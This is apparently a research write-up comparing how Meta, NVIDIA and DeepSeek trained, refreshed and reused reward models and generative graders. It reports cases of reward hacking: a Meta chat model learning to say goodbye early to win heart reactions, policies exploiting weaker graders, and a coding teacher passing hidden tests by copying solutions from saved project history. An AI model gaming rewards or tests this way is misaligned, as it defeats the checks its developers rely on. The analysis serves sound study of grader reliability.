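where π is the probability that a policy writes that answer. If the new policy is three times as likely to write a and twice as likely to write b, the pair counts six times as much. This worked better than standard methods in tests on summaries and chat, and it needed no new labels. It would be a cheap way to refresh a grader, but the possible error grows with the largest weight, so it presumably suits small changes in a policy better than a new release.

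Meta could have separated these causes by asking current annotators to relabel September's pairs or by having the December policy answer September's prompts, but Nie and colleagues don't report either test.

Low accuracy on later data also doesn't mean that a reward model was useless when Meta trained with it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) says accuracy can be misleading when the test prompts and answers differ from those the reward model scores in training. Versions 10 to 13 each came out seven days after one of the four batch dates, so Meta probably trained each version with the reward model from that date, although Nie and colleagues don't say which reward model was used for which version. If so, Meta trained version 11 with the October reward model, which barely beat chance on November's interactive chats, and version 11 raised engagement depth by 18.2%.

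### The failure of version 12

Before each release, Meta also used its reward models to compare the new version with the old one on the same prompts. The win rate is how often the reward model ranked the new version's answer higher. The table shows the single-answer model's win rates alongside the A/B test results, all in per cent.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
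|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.4 | +3.5 |
| 9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, 70.7%, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, and people used it less. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the kind of user traffic in the reward model's training data. This looks like the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues found with simulated graders. However, the drop in depth was small and, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, only just differs from zero.

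If the dates match up as they seem to, version 12 trained against a reward model whose data was only a week old at release, so an outdated reward model doesn't seem to explain the failure. The reward model that compared answers side by side also missed the problem, giving version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic. The two reward models started from the same checkpoint and drew on the same preference data, so they probably made many of the same errors.

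Meta then set a ceiling of 65% on reward-model win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but their figures show version 14 at 68.1% on user traffic. That version produced the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also did well with a win rate above 65%, so the ceiling would have blocked two of Meta's best releases along with its worst.

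The internal win rate looks more useful. The five versions with win rates above 57% on internal traffic all had statistically clear gains in breadth, while the three near or below 50% (8, 12 and 15) did not. The pattern covers only eight releases and is less consistent for depth. Still, it suggests that a developer learns more by checking a grader on traffic the policy hasn't overfitted to than by capping the score.

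The cause of the recovery is also uncertain, because Meta changed several things at once. Besides the ceiling and the new annotation guidelines, it decided not to use models that predict user behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up, as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues cite version 12's failure as one reason for that decision, but don't say whether version 12 had used such rewards.

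### Recent and older prompts

In a more controlled test of the prompts, Meta ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once with conversations from the latest model and once with conversations from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other. This is good evidence for refreshing the prompts, but it doesn't compare an old reward model with a new one. Part of the gain might still come from the reward model, if it scores answers to recent conversations more accurately.

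The prompts can also carry habits from one version to the next. Each prompt contains the conversation so far, including an earlier model's answers, and the policy tends to copy their style. Meta tried to stop this by removing all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Replacing a reward model therefore won't necessarily remove a habit that the old one encouraged.

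Some faults came from the reward model, which favoured English answers to people writing in Hindi. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct this, and together with new fine-tuning data they cut such language errors from 75% to 1.5%. A reward model can therefore need retraining for reasons unrelated to its age.

### From characters to assistants

Meta wanted people to chat more, and annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were. An assistant also has to be correct, and a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct from September to December. What people find engaging depends more on taste and the product's features, so a reward model trained on those rankings may well go out of date faster. Engagement is also a poor measure of an assistant's quality, because a good answer can end the conversation sooner.

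Meta has published one experiment on its assistant, Meta AI, that bears on how long a reward model stays useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chat model, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in heart reactions in past A/B tests. One reward model could rank many versions accurately. Ranking versions is easier than judging single pairs of answers, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out in an average. The paper doesn't give the dates of the training data, so some of the versions may not have been new to the reward model.

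None of those ten versions had been trained directly for heart reactions. When Meta added the reward model to training, alongside graders for helpfulness and safety, the version that gave it the most weight received 28% more hearts. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely to get a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a conversation. The chat model had learned to say goodbye early, sometimes in several turns in a row.

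## NVIDIA's Nemotron models: a grader traced through five reports

The chipmaker NVIDIA also builds open language models called Nemotron, and it has published far more than Meta about the graders for its recent models. In under a year, it described the graders of five models, from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) through *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It also released the weights of three graders, all of them generative reward models (GenRMs).

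| Model trained | Date | Grader's starting checkpoint | Main change | Grader weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Start of the chain | Yes |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | The same Qwen model | Compares every pair of answers | Unclear, may be Nano's grader |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026, report in April | The same Qwen model | Written principles, newer preference data | Yes |
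| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Ultra itself, after supervised fine-tuning | Larger grader, more data | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | A variant of Ultra's grader | Shorter reasoning, one fixed opponent | Not on the report's list |

### The HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA built *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, a classic reward model from 2024, by adding a layer that outputs scores to its own 340-billion-parameter base model. It trained the result on HelpSteer2, a dataset of only ten thousand pairs of answers. Older datasets such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF are about ten times as large. The reward model still scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest of any listed model in June 2024 according to the paper *HelpSteer 2*.

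Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA gave two reasons for building the dataset. Older preference datasets "need to be updated to remain effective" as language models get stronger, and providers of proprietary models such as GPT-4 restrict the commercial use of preference data others make with their models.

By October 2024 NVIDIA had trained a new reward model from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, again using only HelpSteer2 data. The loss combined Bradley–Terry comparisons with predictions of the annotators' ratings. NVIDIA reports a RewardBench score of 94.1% for this model, which is one-fifth the size of the older one. On that benchmark, the newer checkpoint and different loss more than made up for the smaller size.

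In May 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 human-labeled samples covering a wider range of tasks and languages. NVIDIA later used HelpSteer3 data for its Nemotron 3 graders.

### Nemotron 3 Nano: a grader built on Qwen

For Nano, NVIDIA chose a GenRM over a classic reward model, citing research in which GenRMs generalised better, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. It built the GenRM on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. That model has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token. Nano has 31.6 billion and uses 3.2 billion, so its grader was about seven times as large.

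The preference data came from HelpSteer3, votes on the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA used only the LMArena data that was suitable for commercial use. Unlike Meta with Llama 2, NVIDIA doesn't mention comparisons of the policy's own answers in describing this data.

The GenRM reads a conversation and two possible answers, and reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). NVIDIA trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, so the grader had a reward of its own:

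R = −10F − |p₁ − g₁| − |p₂ − g₂| − |p_r − g_r|.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the helpfulness scores that the GenRM predicts, g₁ and g₂ are the scores in the data, and p_r and g_r are the predicted and correct rankings. F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the scores in the data are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the GenRM predicts 3 and 2 with a ranking of 3. It is off by one on both the first score and the ranking, so its reward is −2. A perfect prediction gets a reward of 0. A format error lowers the reward by 10, nearly as much as the largest possible errors in the scores and ranking, which lower it by 13 in total.

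Unlike the classic Bradley–Terry loss, this reward depends on the scores themselves, not just the difference between them. Scores from two such GenRMs should therefore be easier to compare than scores from two classic reward models, provided the data's labellers used the scale the same way.

NVIDIA also trained on each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, so that the GenRM wouldn't learn to favour one position.

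The finished grader scored 87.3 on RM-Bench and 87.4 on JudgeBench, according to its model card (NVIDIA, 2025). In September 2025, NVIDIA had reported scores of 86.2 and 81.4 for a 32-billion-parameter GenRM and called them the highest for any GenRM. The new grader had seven times as many parameters but scored only about one point higher on RM-Bench.

The grader was also weaker in chat than its averages indicate. On RM-Bench it scored 96.9 in mathematics, 94.4 in safety and 81.4 in code, but only 76.5 in chat. NVIDIA mainly wanted a GenRM for chat, since verifiers can check most mathematics and code. The grader scored 77.4 on the benchmark's hard pairs and 94.0 on the easy ones.

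### How pairwise judgments become rewards

The GenRM judges two answers at a time, but reinforcement learning needs one reward per answer. Nano generated 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. Judging them all would have been slow because the GenRM writes out its reasoning for each pair.

NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle instead. The GenRM compared answer 1 with answer 2, answer 2 with answer 3, and so on, ending with answer 16 against answer 1, for a total of 16 comparisons. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, and its base reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores. An answer that scored 4 in one comparison and 3 in the other had a base reward of 3.5.

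If two answers get the same helpfulness score, the ranking r breaks the tie. The first answer gains 3.5 − r points and the second loses as many. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, meaning that the first is better, the first rises to 5.5 and the second falls to 2.5. Oddly, the tied answers end up three points apart, but if the GenRM had scored them 4 and 3, they would have ended up only one point apart. Such cases may be rare, since a GenRM that gives two answers equal scores will probably also rank them close together.

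NVIDIA then found that Nano's output grew quickly during training. Most of the growth was in the model's reasoning, but the GenRM evaluated only the final answers. NVIDIA doesn't count this as reward hacking and compares it to a model using more effort to get a better result. But most chat prompts don't need long reasoning, so NVIDIA added rewards for brevity.

Among the 16 responses to a prompt, the one with the shortest reasoning received half a point more than the one with the longest, with the rest in between. The same rule applied separately to the length of the final answer. The responses with the shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer could each earn another half point, but only if their base reward was at or above the group's 80th percentile. Output became 30% shorter during training, and NVIDIA reported no loss of accuracy.

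Together these rules could move one answer two points ahead of another, half the span of the GenRM's scale. A developer that kept the same GenRM weights for its next model but changed these settings would reward noticeably different answers.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2: the same recipe, perhaps the same weights

In March 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30-billion-parameter model that it trained on a sequence of skills. For the stage that used human preferences, it used a GenRM trained from the same Qwen checkpoint as Nano's, on preference data from the same three sources. NVIDIA cites its work on Nano when describing this GenRM but doesn't name the released weights, so it could be the grader released with Nano or a second one trained with the same recipe.

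Nemotron-Cascade 2 used the GenRM differently from Nano. It also generated 16 answers per prompt, but the GenRM compared all 120 pairs. Each answer was compared with 15 others instead of two, so its reward depended less on which answers happened to be next to it. NVIDIA said it did this to get a high-quality training signal. It kept Nano's rules for combining scores and rewarding brevity.

NVIDIA also stopped using a reward model in instruction-following training. The first Nemotron-Cascade had used one at this stage, but the second used only automatic checks, such as whether an answer stays under 200 words. This saved compute, and NVIDIA relied on the later preference stage to repair any damage to general answer quality.

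### Nemotron 3 Super: newer data from the same start

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on 11 March (NVIDIA, 2026) and published its grader the same day. The grader is a new GenRM, which NVIDIA trained from the original Qwen checkpoint on a larger set of preferences instead of continuing to train Nano's grader. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues support this approach, but NVIDIA doesn't explain why it chose it.

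NVIDIA's model card, *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), again lists HelpSteer3 and the LMArena votes, and adds more chat and safety preferences, some of them recently collected from people. NVIDIA doesn't specify which models wrote the answers that people compared, so the recently collected data may or may not have been on-policy.

NVIDIA also trained Super against its grader for longer than it did Nano. With Nano, it used the GenRM only in a final stage, after training on tasks with checkable answers. With Super, it used the GenRM throughout that earlier stage as well, then ran a final stage with the GenRM alone. Longer training against the grader gives the policy more opportunity to find the grader's errors.

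The other change was that Super's GenRM could follow written principles. NVIDIA used these principles to guide Super's responses about its own identity and safety-related topics.

### Steering with principles

A principle is a rubric that the developer adds to the GenRM's prompt. NVIDIA had released graders of this type before Super. In its example code for a 70-billion-parameter reward model, NVIDIA supplies the word "correctness" as the principle and asks for a yes or no on whether an answer satisfies it.

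The card for Ultra's grader gives a fuller example, in which a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One answer says the model has no access to live data, and the other gives typical temperatures for the city. NVIDIA (2026) supplies the principle that the answer should state that the model has no real-time data, so the first answer should score higher. Without a principle, the GenRM grades on general helpfulness, and the second answer could well score higher.

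A developer that notices its policy making up live information can add this principle for the prompts where this happens. Answers that admit the limitation then score higher and become more common, while the GenRM's weights stay the same.

NVIDIA used principles in this way for Ultra. It trained a chat model in several rounds, tested it after each round on internal benchmarks, and collected data aimed at the weaknesses it found. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a GenRM that follows principles allows such targeted improvements "without retraining the reward model itself". When a prompt comes with several principles, the GenRM gives two helpfulness scores and a ranking for each, then an overall judgment. NVIDIA used only the overall scores as rewards for Ultra.

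Principles can't fix every fault in a grader. A GenRM that can't detect false medical claims won't reliably do so just because its prompt includes a principle about accuracy. A policy can also learn to satisfy the wording of a principle, for example by adding a disclaimer about live data to answers that don't need one.

The principles also make the grader's lineage harder to follow, because NVIDIA's description of how it trained Ultra's chat model doesn't list the ones it used. The weights NVIDIA released are therefore only part of the grader that model trained against.

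### Nemotron 3 Ultra: a policy larger than the old grader

Ultra has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, more than twice as many as the Qwen model behind the earlier graders. NVIDIA built the new GenRM from Ultra's own checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), instead of starting from Qwen again.

NVIDIA increased both the size of the grader and the amount of training data to counter reward hacking. As its policies became larger and more capable, it saw an "increasing tendency for them to exploit weaknesses in the reward model", especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. GenRMs that reason had helped, but substantial failures remained.

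The table compares the number of parameters that each policy and grader uses per token.

| Policy | Policy, billions per token | Grader, billions per token | Grader relative to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 3.2 | 22 | 6.9 times |
| Super | 12 | 22 | 1.8 times |
| Ultra, if NVIDIA had kept the Qwen model | 55 | 22 | 0.4 times |
| Ultra, with its own grader | 55 | 55 | Equal |
| 3.5 Super | 12 | 55 | 4.6 times |

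With the old grader, Ultra would have been the first policy in the chain larger than the model scoring it. NVIDIA's explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that the errors of larger reward models erode a policy's gains more slowly. But NVIDIA gives no figures for how often the policies exploited their graders or how much less this happened with the new GenRM, and it doesn't describe what the policies did to raise their scores.

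NVIDIA also changed several things at once. The new grader was larger, had more training data and shared a starting checkpoint with the policy. Malik and colleagues found that a shared starting checkpoint helped by itself, at least for a small policy. To separate these effects, NVIDIA would have to train the same policy against both graders and have people judge the results.

Sharing a checkpoint could also bias a grader towards answers that resemble what it would have written. NVIDIA similarly warned that one of Google's Gemma models might favour its own work when used both to translate training texts and to check the translations.

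### What the old graders passed on

The new GenRM was built on Ultra, but it may still have picked up some of an earlier grader's preferences through Ultra's training data. To prepare chat examples for Ultra's SFT, NVIDIA sampled several answers to each prompt from GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It then used an existing Nemotron GenRM to choose the best answer, and trained Ultra on conversations built from these choices. The resulting model was the starting checkpoint for the new GenRM. NVIDIA doesn't specify which version of the GenRM chose the answers.

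The new GenRM's influence on Ultra was partly indirect. NVIDIA used it to train a separate copy of the model, which it calls the chat teacher. More than ten such teachers specialised in different skills, such as software engineering, web search and safety. Ultra then learned from the teachers through on-policy distillation, the method Meta used for Muse Glimmer. For each token in Ultra's own answers, training moved the probability Ultra gave it towards the one the relevant teacher gave it.

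As a result, Ultra could learn a habit that the GenRM had rewarded in the chat teacher, even in a stage where the GenRM scored no outputs. NVIDIA repeated the process once, starting some new teachers from the updated model and reusing others from the first round.

### Nemotron 3.5 Super: a faster grader and a fixed opponent

In October 2026, NVIDIA trained "a new variant" of Ultra's GenRM for Nemotron 3.5 Super, and this time the stated reason was speed. A GenRM can write thousands of words before giving a judgment, and NVIDIA's example code for Ultra's grader allows up to 24,576 tokens for each one. NVIDIA penalized the length of the grader's reasoning and had it draft several tokens at once, which together made training substantially faster.

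It isn't clear whether NVIDIA continued from the weights of Ultra's finished GenRM or trained the variant again from Ultra's SFT checkpoint. NVIDIA also gives no accuracy scores for the variant in its account of the change. Shorter reasoning may have made some judgments worse, particularly on difficult pairs.

NVIDIA also stopped comparing the policy's answers with one another. Instead, the GenRM compared each of them with one fixed answer to the same prompt, written by Gemma 4 31B-it, an open model from Google. NVIDIA doesn't explain this change, but the old method could score equally good answers differently. If the GenRM gives an answer a lower score when it is compared with a better one, two equally good answers might get a 3 and a 4 just because one had stronger neighbours in the circle. Comparing both with the same fixed answer avoids this problem.

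A fixed opponent should also reduce the effect of position bias. If the GenRM scores the first answer higher, and the policy's answers always appear in the same position, the bias shifts all their scores by about the same amount. The update depends on how each answer's score compares with the group's average, so the shift mostly cancels out.

The disadvantage is that the opponent doesn't improve along with the policy. Once nearly all of the policy's answers are much better than Gemma's, their scores may bunch together near the top of the scale, leaving little difference between them to train on. The choice of opponent also becomes part of the grader, because a developer could change the rewards by replacing Gemma's answers with another model's, without changing the GenRM.

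In the last change, NVIDIA combined rubrics differently. Ultra's chat teacher had trained on the GenRM's overall score, but for 3.5 Super NVIDIA averaged the separate rubric scores. Suppose an answer scores 5 for style, 5 for completeness and 1 for accuracy. The average is about 3.7, whereas a GenRM's overall score might be 2 because of the inaccuracy. Averaging makes the weight of each rubric predictable, but it also allows high scores on other rubrics to offset a serious fault.

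The training data included newly collected preferences, updated facts about the model's identity and abilities, and more material to stop the model mixing languages. From NVIDIA's description, the new preferences could have been used to train the GenRM, the policy or both. As with Ultra, NVIDIA used the grader to train a separate teacher, and 3.5 Super then learned from that teacher in two stages. The teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second.

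### An older grader for a newer policy

3.5 Super is newer than Ultra, so its grader came from an older generation of models, but the grader was also much larger than the policy. With Ultra, NVIDIA had worried about graders that were smaller or less capable than the policy. By that standard, an old grader can suit a new, smaller model better than it suited the large model it first scored.

Although it is smaller, 3.5 Super beats Ultra on several of NVIDIA's tests. It scores 60.7 against 54.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 78.9 against 67.9 on BrowseComp, which tests web research. Ultra leads on others, such as IFBench, which tests instruction following, by 82.9 to 70.9. Neither model is clearly more capable, and none of these tests measures how well either would grade the other's answers.

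The results for chat, the skill that the GenRM mainly trains, are contradictory. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, 3.5 Super scores 52.7 and Ultra scores 34.3. But on Text Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote, 3.5 Super and Ultra are about level after an adjustment for style. 3.5 Super has a preliminary rating of 1420 ± 12, and Ultra has 1426 ± 7. Without that adjustment, 3.5 Super is behind, with 1413 to Ultra's 1445. With an adjustment for factual accuracy, it is ahead, with 1441 to Ultra's 1386.

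NVIDIA tracked the progress of this training with an internal chat benchmark that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. NVIDIA may therefore have ended up with a model that suits an AI judge better than it suits people. This is a familiar risk when a developer uses models for both training and testing, but the comparison can't establish that it happened here, because the two models differ in size and in most of their training, and the Arena ratings disagree with one another.

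### Judges and verifiers for everything else

The GenRM has never been NVIDIA's only grader. NVIDIA also trained Nano on tasks in which programs checked the result, for example by comparing a database with its correct final state after the model finished an office task. For questions about long documents, NVIDIA used another Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as a judge, and it used that model again for Nemotron-Cascade 2. For 3.5 Super, it trained one teacher on mathematics and science with DeepSeek-V4-Flash judging whether answers were correct. NVIDIA moved its preference grader onto its own model but kept using other developers' models for some other grading.

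Policies can exploit verifiers too. Ultra's software engineering teacher earned its reward when its changes to a program passed hidden tests. The correct solution was sometimes in the project's saved history or online, and a model could pass by copying it instead of solving the problem. NVIDIA deleted the later history and blocked the commands that could download it again. The tests could stay the same because the weakness was in what the model could access.

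### What outsiders can test

NVIDIA released the GenRMs for Nano and Super under the Apache 2.0 licence and the one for Ultra under OpenMDW, another open licence. The report's list of released checkpoints for 3.5 Super doesn't include its faster variant. The HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 preference data is also public. For Ultra's GenRM, NVIDIA used an updated version of its public dataset Nemotron-RLHF-GenRM-v1 and said it planned to publish the update as version 2.

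Of the graders' model cards that the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, only Nano's includes benchmark scores. But all three graders' weights are public, as are the models they graded, so outsiders could make much of the comparison themselves. They could sample answers from Nano, Super and Ultra, have people choose between the answers, and measure how often each grader agrees with those choices. If the older graders did well on Nano's answers but poorly on Ultra's, this would support NVIDIA's decision to replace them. Meta ran a similar test on its chat characters, but outsiders can't repeat it without Meta's reward models.

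This kind of test would still not check the part of NVIDIA's claim about what a policy does when it trains against a weak grader. Checking that would require training a policy as large as Ultra twice, once with each GenRM. Just running Ultra's GenRM takes at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips or sixteen older H100s.

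## DeepSeek: from separate reward models to a policy that grades itself

NVIDIA built its latest graders from its own models but kept them separate from the policies they scored. For its V4 models in 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped separate reward models for open-ended tasks and had the policy score its own answers. The table shows how DeepSeek's graders for these tasks changed over five models.

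| Model trained | Date | Grader for open-ended tasks | Grader's starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | A reward model, plus V3 itself as a judge | V3 after supervised fine-tuning |
| R1 | January 2025 | Two classic reward models | Not specified |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | A GenRM with a rubric for each prompt | Not specified |
| V4 | 2026 | The policy itself, acting as a GenRM | The policy |
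| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |

### V3: a reward model and V3's own votes

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek scored the model's answers with rules wherever it could, for example by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the correct one or running code against test cases. DeepSeek considers such rules hard to exploit. A reward model scored the other answers. If a question had a reference answer that could be worded in many ways, the reward model judged whether the policy's answer matched it. For questions without a right answer, such as creative writing prompts, the reward model scored the policy's answer using only the question and the answer itself.

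DeepSeek trained this reward model from V3's SFT checkpoints, much as NVIDIA later did for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The preference data included the reasoning behind each reward as well as the reward itself, which DeepSeek says helped limit reward hacking on some tasks. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether the reward model also wrote out its reasoning when it scored answers, which would already have made it a GenRM.

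DeepSeek also had V3 judge its own answers to open-ended questions several times and used the votes as feedback in training. This approach followed constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. DeepSeek says the votes significantly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, but doesn't explain how it divided the grading between the votes and the reward model.

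V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench with one vote and 89.6 with six, a small gain. If the six votes had been independent and each 87% likely to be right, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. V3 evidently made many of the same mistakes on every vote, although a few of these may be errors in the benchmark's labels. Voting removes random mistakes but not consistent ones, so a policy that trains on its own votes will learn from the mistakes that remain.

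### R1: reward models trained on V3's preferences

A month later, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, built on the same base model as V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning with more SFT in between. In the second stage, rules scored mathematics, code and logic, while two classic reward models scored general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek says it built on V3's pipeline, with a similar mix of preference pairs and prompts, but doesn't say whether it reused any of V3's pairs.

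DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. V3 labelled every pair, judging each one four times with the answers in random order to reduce position bias. DeepSeek kept a pair only if the average scores differed by more than one point, and it balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The reward model had the same architecture as R1 apart from its scoring layer. DeepSeek doesn't make clear which models wrote the answers, so the data may not have been on-policy.

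DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines. It doesn't say whether people or a model applied the labels. The safety model scored R1's reasoning as well as its answer, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer.

V3 and the R1 series influenced each other. V3's preferences shaped R1 through the helpfulness model, but V3 had already learned from data that models in the R1 series wrote before R1's release. If that data made V3 favor some style of answer, V3's preferences could have reinforced the same style in R1.

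DeepSeek used an even older model, V2.5, to help build R1's verifiers. For more than 7,600 competitive programming problems, V2.5 wrote programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and known wrong solutions to pick the tests that caught errors. An old model can safely do this job because the solutions provide an independent check on its work, which V3's 66,000 labels lacked.

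### Why R1 trained on preferences for only 400 steps

The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the two reward models only in the last 400. It had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. As evidence, it published a graph from a run with the helpfulness model. During that run, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

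This is a rare published example of reward hacking in a developer's own large-scale training. Gao and colleagues tracked the quality that the reward model was supposed to predict, whereas DeepSeek tracked programming, which the helpfulness model wasn't there to judge. DeepSeek's graph therefore shows that training for this reward damaged another skill, but not when people would have stopped preferring the answers.

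The time limit seems to have worked. Over the whole second stage, R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. Its scores on two chat benchmarks rose more, from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard and from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0. The ArenaHard score may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek had V3 label the preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, and the helpfulness model could have learned what that prompt leads a judge to favour.

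DeepSeek concluded that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks without a reliable grader, it relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. It hoped that a robust reward model would eventually remove the need for this limit.

### A stronger policy isn't always a better judge

DeepSeek was also working on GenRMs. In April 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* reported RewardBench scores for the DeepSeek-GRM family of GenRMs and for R1 used as an ordinary judge. The table also includes V3's scores from the V3 report.

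| Grader | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 as a judge | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| R1 as a judge | 97.1 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 671 billion parameters | 95.8 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 86.6 | 88.4 |

R1 was newer than V3 and far better at mathematics and programming. As a judge, it was much better on reasoning but worse on safety and difficult chat questions, and its average score was lower. The two papers may have used different prompts, so small differences mean little, but a gap of nearly 14 points on safety is hard to explain that way. A developer that switches to its latest model as a judge could get a worse grader for some tasks. The specialised GenRM had more even scores, which suggests that training a model to judge is worthwhile.

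More votes also helped these GenRMs only modestly. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 with one vote, 87.7 with eight and 88.5 with 32, which matched the 671-billion-parameter version's score with one vote.

### V3.2: a rubric for every prompt

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was using a GenRM in place of R1's pair of reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the GenRM scored general tasks with a separate rubric for each prompt. A condolence letter could therefore be judged by different criteria from a comparison of phone contracts, whereas R1's helpfulness model applied whatever general standard it had learned. DeepSeek doesn't say in its account of this training which model it built the GenRM from or who wrote the rubrics.

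DeepSeek had used preference rewards only at the end of R1's training. For V3.2, it combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage that ran for thousands of steps, to stop the model forgetting one skill while learning another. The change suggests that DeepSeek trusted the GenRM more than it had trusted R1's reward models, but the account has no graph like R1's to show whether reward hacking had become less of a problem.

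DeepSeek's account of V3.2-Exp, an experimental version released in September 2025, is the closest it comes to reporting that it left its training rewards unchanged between releases. The model had a new attention mechanism, the part that relates words to one another, and DeepSeek wanted to know whether the change had reduced quality. It says that V3.2-Exp and its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, "share an identical post-training strategy". The two models had close ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. An identical strategy presumably includes the same kind of grader, but DeepSeek could still have retrained the grader and changed its weights.

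For V3.2, DeepSeek also began to generate verifiers at scale. An AI agent invented tasks, such as planning a three-day trip within a budget, and wrote a solution and a checking program for each. If the solution failed the check, the agent could revise either one until the solution passed. DeepSeek then dropped the tasks that V3.2 never solved in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter removes tasks with impossible checks but is less effective at removing those with checks that are too lenient, since V3.2 would pass them easily.

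### DeepSeekMath-V2: a prover that keeps its verifier busy

DeepSeek had left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because proofs are hard to check. A rule can compare a final number with the right one, but a proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* addressed this with two models that improve together, one writing proofs and the other checking them. The second model, which DeepSeek calls a verifier, is a trained language model rather than a fixed set of tests.

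The loop starts with the verifier, which learns to find faults in proofs. Language models sometimes report faults that aren't there, so DeepSeek added "meta-verification", a second check on whether the reported faults are real. DeepSeek then used the verifier to train the prover. It also rewarded the prover for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them.

As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier's old training data no longer covers them. DeepSeek therefore uses more computing power to check the new proofs, turns the results into labels without human labeling, and trains the verifier on the labeled proofs.

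A hypothetical example shows why extra checking can work. Suppose the verifier detects a subtle mistake in only 30% of its attempts. In eight independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, chance of detecting the mistake at least once. But more attempts also produce more false alarms. If the verifier wrongly reports a mistake in a correct proof 5% of the time, eight attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A second check that removes nine in ten false alarms reduces this to about 4%. DeepSeek can then label the proof with some confidence and train the verifier to reach the same verdict in one attempt.

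This gives the verifier fresh, on-policy data whenever the prover changes, which is what Meta paid annotators to supply every week for Llama 2. But it has the same weakness that showed up in V3's votes. If the verifier never recognises a certain kind of mistake, more attempts won't help it find one. The loop will label the faulty proof as correct and then train the verifier on that label.

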